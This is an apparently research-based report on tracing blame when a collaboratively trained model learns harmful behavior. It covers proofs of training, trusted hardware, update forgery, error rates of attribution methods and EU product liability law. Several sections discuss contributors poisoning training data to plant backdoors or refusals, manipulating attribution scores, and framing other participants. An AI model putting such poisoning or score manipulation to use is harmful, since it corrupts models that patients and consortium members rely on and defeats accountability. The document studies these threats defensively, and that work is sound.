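Semicolons separate the rows. The verifier picks a list of numbers, here (1, 1), and multiplies it by B to get (2, 3), then by A to get (8, 18). Multiplying (1, 1) by the claimed C gives (8, 19), so the claim is false. With numbers chosen at random from a large range, a wrong answer almost never passes. For big matrices, this is much quicker than multiplying A by B. The proof systems for neural networks use random challenges in more elaborate ways and add commitments to keep the matrices secret.

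Producing these proofs takes the trainer a lot of computing time. A system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each full training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters by training only adapters. Each step took up to 249 seconds to prove and less than four to check. Xia and colleagues estimate that this proving time is about a thousand times as long as the training step itself.

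Each of those steps used a single example, while real training steps use many. Even with one example per step, proving 10,000 steps at 249 seconds each would take 29 days, not counting the commitments, which took up to nine minutes in the tests. Contributors could prove their steps in parallel, and a consortium with a short fine-tuning run could conceivably do this. Proving a full training run of a large language model is not feasible with these methods.

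There are cheaper proofs, but they establish less:

| System | What it checks | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every step of full training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Every step of adapter training | 13 billion | Up to 249 seconds per one-example step |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

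Liang and colleagues call their method a proof of training, but it does not cover the training itself. The trainer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model did on them. The 131 seconds adds up timings for separate operations and is not the time for one complete proof. In a dispute, a coordinator that won't release its model could use such a proof to show how readily the model produces refusals about migraine. That would settle whether the behavior exists, but not whose data taught it.

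*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proves a link between a model and a dataset that an authority has signed, also without proving the individual training steps. This could reassure a patient that a hospital's model was trained on approved records, but it is weaker evidence than a proof of every step.

ZkAudit may be the most useful design for tracing. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the trainer first commits to the data and the model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed files and a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could find out how many of hospital 3's records contain a certain phrase without reading the records. In principle, an auditor could also request an attribution score, so the contributors would not have to trust the coordinator to run the method honestly.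 So far ZkAudit has handled a network with 3.5 million parameters, at 328 seconds per training step.

All these systems compute with whole numbers instead of ordinary decimals. The parties would have to train the real model with the same arithmetic, or the proof would be about a slightly different model.

### Trusted hardware

Special processors offer much faster proof. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a chip whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software loaded into it, so a hospital can check that the coordinator is running the agreed program before sending an update. The hospital must trust the chip's manufacturer, unlike with a zero-knowledge proof, which relies only on mathematical assumptions.

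Size has been the main obstacle. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers it often impractical to run all of the training inside an ordinary processor's enclave, so it leaves the heavy work to an unprotected graphics chip and has the enclave recheck a random sample. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that protected computing on graphics chips did not yet work across several chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypts the links between chips. Protecting the largest training runs is harder because they use thousands of chips in many machines, but aggregation for a few hospitals needs only one machine.

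An enclave protects the calculation but not its inputs. Wu and colleagues point out that a coordinator controls the network connection, so it can keep some updates from reaching the enclave. It may also be able to return the enclave to an earlier state and repeat a round until it gets the participants it wants. They propose that several enclaves in different places share an append-only ledger. If up to f servers may be dishonest, aggregation waits until f + 1 servers have reported which updates arrived, so at least one report is honest. They ran this system on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 contributors.

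The signed fingerprint covers the software but not the data. An enclave would run the same software on 250 backdoored documents as on clean ones, so the parties still need commitments to the data.

### Different data, same update

If the parties kept no commitments, hospital 3 could later produce a harmless dataset and claim that its update came from that data. In the simple model whose parameter is the mean of its data, a batch containing 3 and 3 has the same average gradient as one containing 1 and 5, so both produce the same training step. Nobody could tell from the step which batch the hospital used.

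Different batches of data can produce nearly the same training step, a property called forgeability. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 by replacing batches, and argued that it undermines any attempt to prove, from the parameters alone, that someone did or did not train on a given example. Forgery could help a guilty contributor deny what data it used, or help a coordinator frame an innocent one by presenting bad data that appear to explain an honest update.

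Later work suggests that forgery is much harder than it first seemed. Baluta and colleagues proved in 2023 that some training steps previously considered forgeable could not be forged if the match had to be exact. Small mismatches also grew into visible differences as training continued. Suliman and colleagues reported in 2024 that the gradients from forged batches differed from the originals by more than hardware differences would explain, so a verifier with a tight tolerance could detect them. The one-parameter model is easy to forge because the batch has to match only one number, while a batch for a large network has to match millions or billions using only real words or valid pixel values.

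These results protect a record of individual steps. The finished model alone may still not be enough to determine who contributed what, because different updates can produce the same parameters, as in the three histories of A and B.

Committing to a dataset by publishing its fingerprint before training removes most of the risk of forgery, because a forged dataset would also have to match that fingerprint. Exact replay of the training run also helps, because it allows no tolerance that could conceal a forgery.

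### What complete records leave open

Su and colleagues say they do not try to determine whether a contributor's data are harmless. Their audits caught contributors that swapped labels after committing to their data. If hospital 3 had committed to records that already contained the planted refusals and trained on them correctly, it would have passed every audit.

Records of where data came from have a similar limit. Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *PROXAI*, note that such records usually stop where training begins and offer little help in explaining a particular output. Their system tries to trace a bad prediction to the training examples behind it, using influence functions or TracIn, and then follows those examples back through every step that prepared them. This could reveal, for example, that a faulty script had filled empty fields with a refusal. But the link from the prediction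 to the examples is still an estimate, subject to the errors of the method used, and proving that the coordinator calculated it correctly would not make it more accurate.

If contributors A and B each supplied 300 bad documents, a perfect log would show that all 600 were used to train the model, in which rounds, and with what weights. Someone would still have to retrain the model without those documents to find out whether it would have behaved differently.

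## Is such a finding strong enough to hold someone responsible?

A tracing method can make mistakes even when the records are complete and honest. Most contributors to a large project are innocent, so even a low error rate can produce more false accusations than true ones.

### How many of the accused are responsible

Suppose 1,000 contributors trained a model and five of them supplied the data behind a bad behavior. A tracing method detects 95% of responsible contributors and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, it flags 4.75 of the five and 19.9 of the other 995. Only about 19% of the contributors it flags are therefore responsible, even though it classifies about 98% of all contributors correctly.

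In a consortium of ten with one responsible contributor, the same method flags an average of 0.95 responsible contributors and 0.18 innocent ones, so 84% of its flags are correct. Both figures follow from one rule:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false positive rate)

The ratio in parentheses is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. A flag raises the odds from 5:995 to about 1:4 in the large project, and from 1:9 to about 5:1 in the consortium.

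The odds before the flag should also account for the possibility that no single contributor caused the behavior. If there is only a 30% chance that one of the ten contributors caused it, and it otherwise came from the starting model, the share of correct flags falls from 84% to about 60%. A method like FLForensics, which nearly always flags someone, would be right even less often without a separate test for an attack.

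A second method helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two methods' errors were independent, about 92% of the contributors flagged by both in the large project would be responsible. But both methods may flag an honest hospital because its patients are unusual. If the second method flagged half of the 20 innocent contributors that the first had flagged, only 31% of those flagged by both would be responsible.

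The false positive rate would have to be about 0.025% for 95% of the flags in the large project to be correct. Researchers would need to test roughly 12,000 honest contributors without a false flag to show that a method achieves this rate. The main *FedAttr* results included 84 judgments of honest contributors.

A flag too weak to justify blame can still be a good reason to inspect a contributor. By inspecting the 25 flagged contributors instead of all 1,000, the coordinator could expect to find 95% of the responsible ones. A consortium could reasonably require little evidence to inspect a contributor, more to suspend one, and much more to demand money.

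### When contributors gain from distorting the scores

Error rates measured in a laboratory may not hold once money depends on attribution scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a data provider could raise its attribution-based pay to several times what it would have earned honestly. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that the party that trains a model and computes the scores could move chosen examples to the top of the ranking with a small loss of accuracy. Both studies used centralized training. In federated training, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found that one participant could inflate its own score without hurting the model's accuracy, while most honest participants' shares fell.

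These attacks inflated scores that decide credit or pay. Gao and colleagues warn that manipulation could also lead a consortium to misidentify harmful participants, but they did not design their attack to escape blame or frame anyone. Evidence that a contributor can inflate its credit does not show that it can do either.

A contributor that wants credit has to raise its score on a general measure such as accuracy. One that wants to escape blame would have to lower its score for a behavior it is still causing, and one that wants to frame hospital 2 would have to raise a score that depends mainly on what hospital 2 sends. Escaping blame and framing another contributor may both be harder than gaining credit, although a saboteur has the advantage of knowing which behavior investigators will eventually examine. Shan and colleagues warned of framing through "false flag" attacks.

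The signed logs and replays described earlier protect better against a dishonest coordinator than against a dishonest contributor. Yadav and colleagues note that nobody can detect their manipulation without access to the training process or its logs, and a replay would provide that access. But a replay cannot show why a contributor chose its data. It is therefore safer to treat a high score as a reason to retrain without the suspected contributor's data.

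One party can also pose as several contributors. Suppose a single operator controls all five responsible accounts in the large project. If the method flags those five along with 20 innocent contributors, the coordinator has accused 21 parties, only one of which is responsible. Expelling the five accounts will achieve little if the operator can open new ones.

### From cause to fault

Suppose the consortium has established that hospital 3's contribution caused the model to refuse questions about migraine. Several different events at the hospital could explain that finding:

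| What happened | Evidence that could show it | Was the hospital at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee planted the refusals | Messages, access logs, edit history | Usually |
| An outsider broke in and changed the records | Login records, traces of the intrusion | Only if its security was careless |
| A script filled empty fields with placeholder text | The script and the tests run on it | Only if reasonable checks would have caught it |
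| A supplier's model passed on a hidden habit | Purchase records, retraining with other summaries | Probably not, if no practical check would have found it |
| The patients were unusual and the records accurate | The original patient notes | No |

An attribution score could be the same in all five cases.

Courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose checking its records would cost hospital 3 €20,000 and lower the chance of a €1 million loss from 7% to 2%. The check would reduce the average loss by €50,000, so skipping it would be careless. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but evidence about the cost of the precaution and the harm it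 would prevent still matters.

The formula gives a different result for a habit inherited from a supplier's model. If a human reader could not have found the habit, reading every summary would not have reduced the risk, so the hospital was not careless merely for skipping that step. It might still have been careless in choosing the supplier. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also depends on what a party knew or should have known.

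Punishing hospitals for having unusual patients would be especially unfair, since a consortium may need a hospital because it treats patients the others rarely see. If unusual but accurate records led to accusations, those hospitals would have good reason to stay out.

### How courts deal with several causes

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is close to asking whether a contributor's leave-one-out effect is large enough that removing their data would have prevented the behavior. If it takes 250 bad documents to produce the behavior, two contributors with 150 each would both meet the test. With 300 each, neither would, because the other's documents would have been enough to produce it.

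American law can treat someone as a cause of harm even if the harm would have happened without them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, each of two independent fires that merge and burn down a house can count as a cause if either would have been enough. In another of its examples, three people lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain. One person's force would not have been enough, but any two people's would have been, so no single person was necessary. All three still count as causes. The same reasoning applies to three contributors who each supply 150 bad documents, if 300 are enough to teach the model the behavior and 150 are not.

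Legal scholars often express this rule by asking whether a party's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm:

| Bad documents (250 needed) | But-for test | Necessary part of a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| A 150, B 150 | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| A 300, B 300 | Neither is a cause | Both are causes |
| A 150, B 150, C 150 | None is a cause | All are causes |
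| A 300, B 1 | Only A is a cause | A is a cause; B is one only if a court may divide A's documents |

B's status in the last row, like the degree of responsibility, depends on whether a court treats A's documents as one unit. Under the Restatement, a party is not liable for a trivial contribution to a harm if other contributions were enough to cause it, which avoids an unfair result.

A different problem arises when only one party caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. The same rule could help a patient if two hospitals had both been careless but nobody could tell from the records whose data caused the injury. It would not justify suing all 1,000 contributors to an open project, because nearly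 all of them did nothing wrong.

In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the same court dealt with a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters could not identify which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from each company according to its market share. A contributor's share of the training data would be a poor substitute, because a tiny share can be enough to create a backdoor.

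Joint and several liability helps the victim once several parties are liable for the same harm. The victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and that party can then try to recover part of it from the others. If a court awards a patient €90,000 against the coordinator and hospital 3, the patient can collect all of it from the coordinator without knowing how much each party contributed. If hospital 3 is bankrupt, the coordinator bears the loss, not the patient.

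### Would a court accept an attribution score?

In US federal courts, a judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. Under Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards govern its use, and how widely specialists accept it.

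Attribution methods do well on some of these points and badly on others. Researchers have published many methods and tested them, but mostly on behaviors they had planted themselves. An accused hospital's lawyer could ask for the false positive rate on ordinary behaviors in a consortium like this one, and the expert would probably have no good answer. The lawyer could also cite Schoenegger and Roth's comparison of 12 methods, which often ranked the same documents differently. A commitment proves less, only that a certain record was in the hospital's dataset, but it would be much easier to defend.

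A consortium could measure the error rate before any dispute. It could plant harmless behaviors in small practice models through randomly chosen contributors, include some runs with no planted behavior, and ask an investigator to trace any planted behavior without knowing the answers. With ten contributors, 34 practice runs would give at least 300 judgments of innocent contributors. If none were wrong and the judgments were independent, the false positive rate would probably be below 1%. Judgments from the same run are not fully independent, so the upper limit would be somewhat higher than 1%.

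Courts may also hesitate to rely on statistics alone. In the consortium of ten, a flag makes hospital 3's responsibility 84% likely, which is above the 50% threshold that common-law courts generally apply in civil cases. But the same calculation would apply to any hospital the method flagged. Evidence specific to hospital 3, such as the refusal text in its records or the result of a removal test, would make a much stronger case.

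### What the EU's new product liability law covers

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and caused damage, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved the date forward by one day.

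Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers remain responsible when they design products that can learn unexpected behavior, so they cannot escape liability by arguing that they did not expect it.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use professionally. A patient injured because a model refused to discuss migraine treatment might therefore have a claim. Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own. A drug company that wasted a year on a bad prediction from OpenFold3 would have to rely on its contracts or other laws.

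In a joint project, the coordinator that develops and supplies the model is the most obvious manufacturer. But a party can also become a manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on a product. If five hospitals release a model under all their names, a patient may be able to sue any of them for a defect in the model, no matter whose data caused it.

Open projects may fall outside these rules, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Contributing to such software does not count as putting it on the market. If a company builds the software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the software, while the original developers are not. A project that releases a model's parameters but keeps its code or data closed might have trouble relying on this exclusion, which describes software with openly shared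 source code.

### Can data or updates be components?

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the whole product defective. A component is "any item, whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected to it. That seems broad enough to include training data, but the Directive never mentions training data and states that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether training data counts as a component.

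Raw data are the hardest contribution to classify as a component. Hospital 3's records are information, and the finished model does not contain them as a separate part, only the changes they caused in its parameters. A court could still decide that an intangible item can be a component without being a product.

An update from federated training is a closer case, because the coordinator adds it directly to the model's parameters. But an update on its own is a list of numbers that performs no function, and averaging blends it with all the others. The "software updates" in the Directive are new versions that a manufacturer supplies for an existing product, not training updates like these.

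A separately trained module, like those in FlexOlmo, most plausibly counts as a component because it is working software, remains identifiable in the finished model, and can be removed by the coordinator. So a hospital might be liable as a component maker if it supplies a module but not if it supplies records, even if both would teach the model the same behavior.

Even a component maker has a defense if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. In the earlier example, where the refusals appeared only when two hospitals' data were combined, each hospital could argue that its own data was safe and that the coordinator created the problem.

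The Directive also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. That person becomes a manufacturer unless they can prove that the damage came from a part they did not change. A company that fine-tuned all of a model's parameters would find this difficult to prove, because it would have to trace the behavior to the earlier training. A company that only added a separate module could switch that module off and test whether the behavior remained.

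### Evidence, presumptions and shared liability

A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the coordinator is the defendant, this evidence could include saved models, individual updates and training logs. The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the coordinator fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

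The duty covers only evidence that the defendant has. With secure aggregation, the coordinator never received the individual updates, so it could not disclose them. The Directive also leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. A patient who sued only the coordinator might therefore be unable to obtain Hospital 3's records.

A defendant may also have to prepare new documents by organizing existing evidence. It is less clear whether a court could order a coordinator to calculate attribution scores, and retraining the model goes well beyond organizing evidence. National laws may differ. The law firm Covington (2025), in an overview updated in August 2026, reports that Denmark's draft explicitly allows courts to order newly compiled documents. Finland's draft covers only how a party presents existing evidence and does not let courts enforce such orders with fines.

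Under the Directive, a patient who faces excessive difficulty in proving that the model was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, has to show only that this is likely. The court then presumes it unless the defendant proves otherwise. The European Parliament and Council explicitly considered claims that would otherwise require explaining how an AI system works inside.

These presumptions connect a product's defect to the damage, but do not clearly connect a contributor's data to the defect. A patient suing the coordinator can therefore succeed without any tracing, but a patient suing hospital 3 as a component maker may have to show that the hospital's component made the model defective.

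When several parties are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim full compensation from any of them. A manufacturer remains liable even if a third party also helped cause the damage, for example by exploiting a security flaw in the product. The coordinator could not reduce a patient's compensation by blaming someone who had broken into hospital 3. After paying, it could seek repayment from other liable parties under national law, and tracing would matter most at this stage. The coordinator could not count on the presumptions that helped the patient, so it might have to pay for a behavior it could not trace to anyone.

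Manufacturers may have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A coordinator might raise this defense for a trait the model learned from harmless-looking data. But even if the source was hidden, testing the finished model might have revealed the behavior. Covington lists nine countries whose laws or drafts keep this defense, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft does not.

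### How far countries have adopted the rules

An EU directive requires each member state to pass its own law, and many were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Until Austria's parliament acts, a patient there may have to rely on the older national law, under which it is disputed whether software was a product.

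### Dividing liability in a contract

A consortium's contract cannot take away an injured person's rights under the Directive, but it can determine which members bear the cost. The Directive specifically allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small company that supplies a software component. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

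The contract should give the coordinator access to the evidence it would need, because the Directive may not require disclosure from a hospital that nobody has sued. Hospital 3 could agree to show its committed records to an independent investigator if a dispute arises. The parties should also keep their records for as long as someone could bring a claim. An injured person generally has ten years from when the product goes on the market to start a claim, or up to 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so the consortium could need to keep its records for much longer if it keeps retraining the model.

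The contract also needs a rule for cases in which tracing gives no clear answer. The simplest is to divide the cost equally, but this weakens each member's reason to be careful. In the earlier example, hospital 3 spent €20,000 on a check that prevented an average loss of €50,000. If ten hospitals share losses equally, the check reduces hospital 3's own share by only €5,000, so the hospital may skip it.

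The members could avoid this by attaching penalties to duties they can verify without tracing. For example, the contract could require each hospital to check its records and log which outside models wrote any of them, with a €25,000 penalty if an auditor finds it did not. If audits were certain, skipping the €20,000 check would no longer save money. The auditor would need evidence of what the hospital did, not of how its data changed the model.

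Large open projects have fewer options, because a contract is hard to enforce if nobody knows who is behind an account. They could require verified identities, or a deposit for each account, which the operator would lose if the account broke the rules. An operator with ten accounts would then risk ten deposits. But the deposit would have to be small enough for honest volunteers to afford, so it could cover only a small part of any serious harm.
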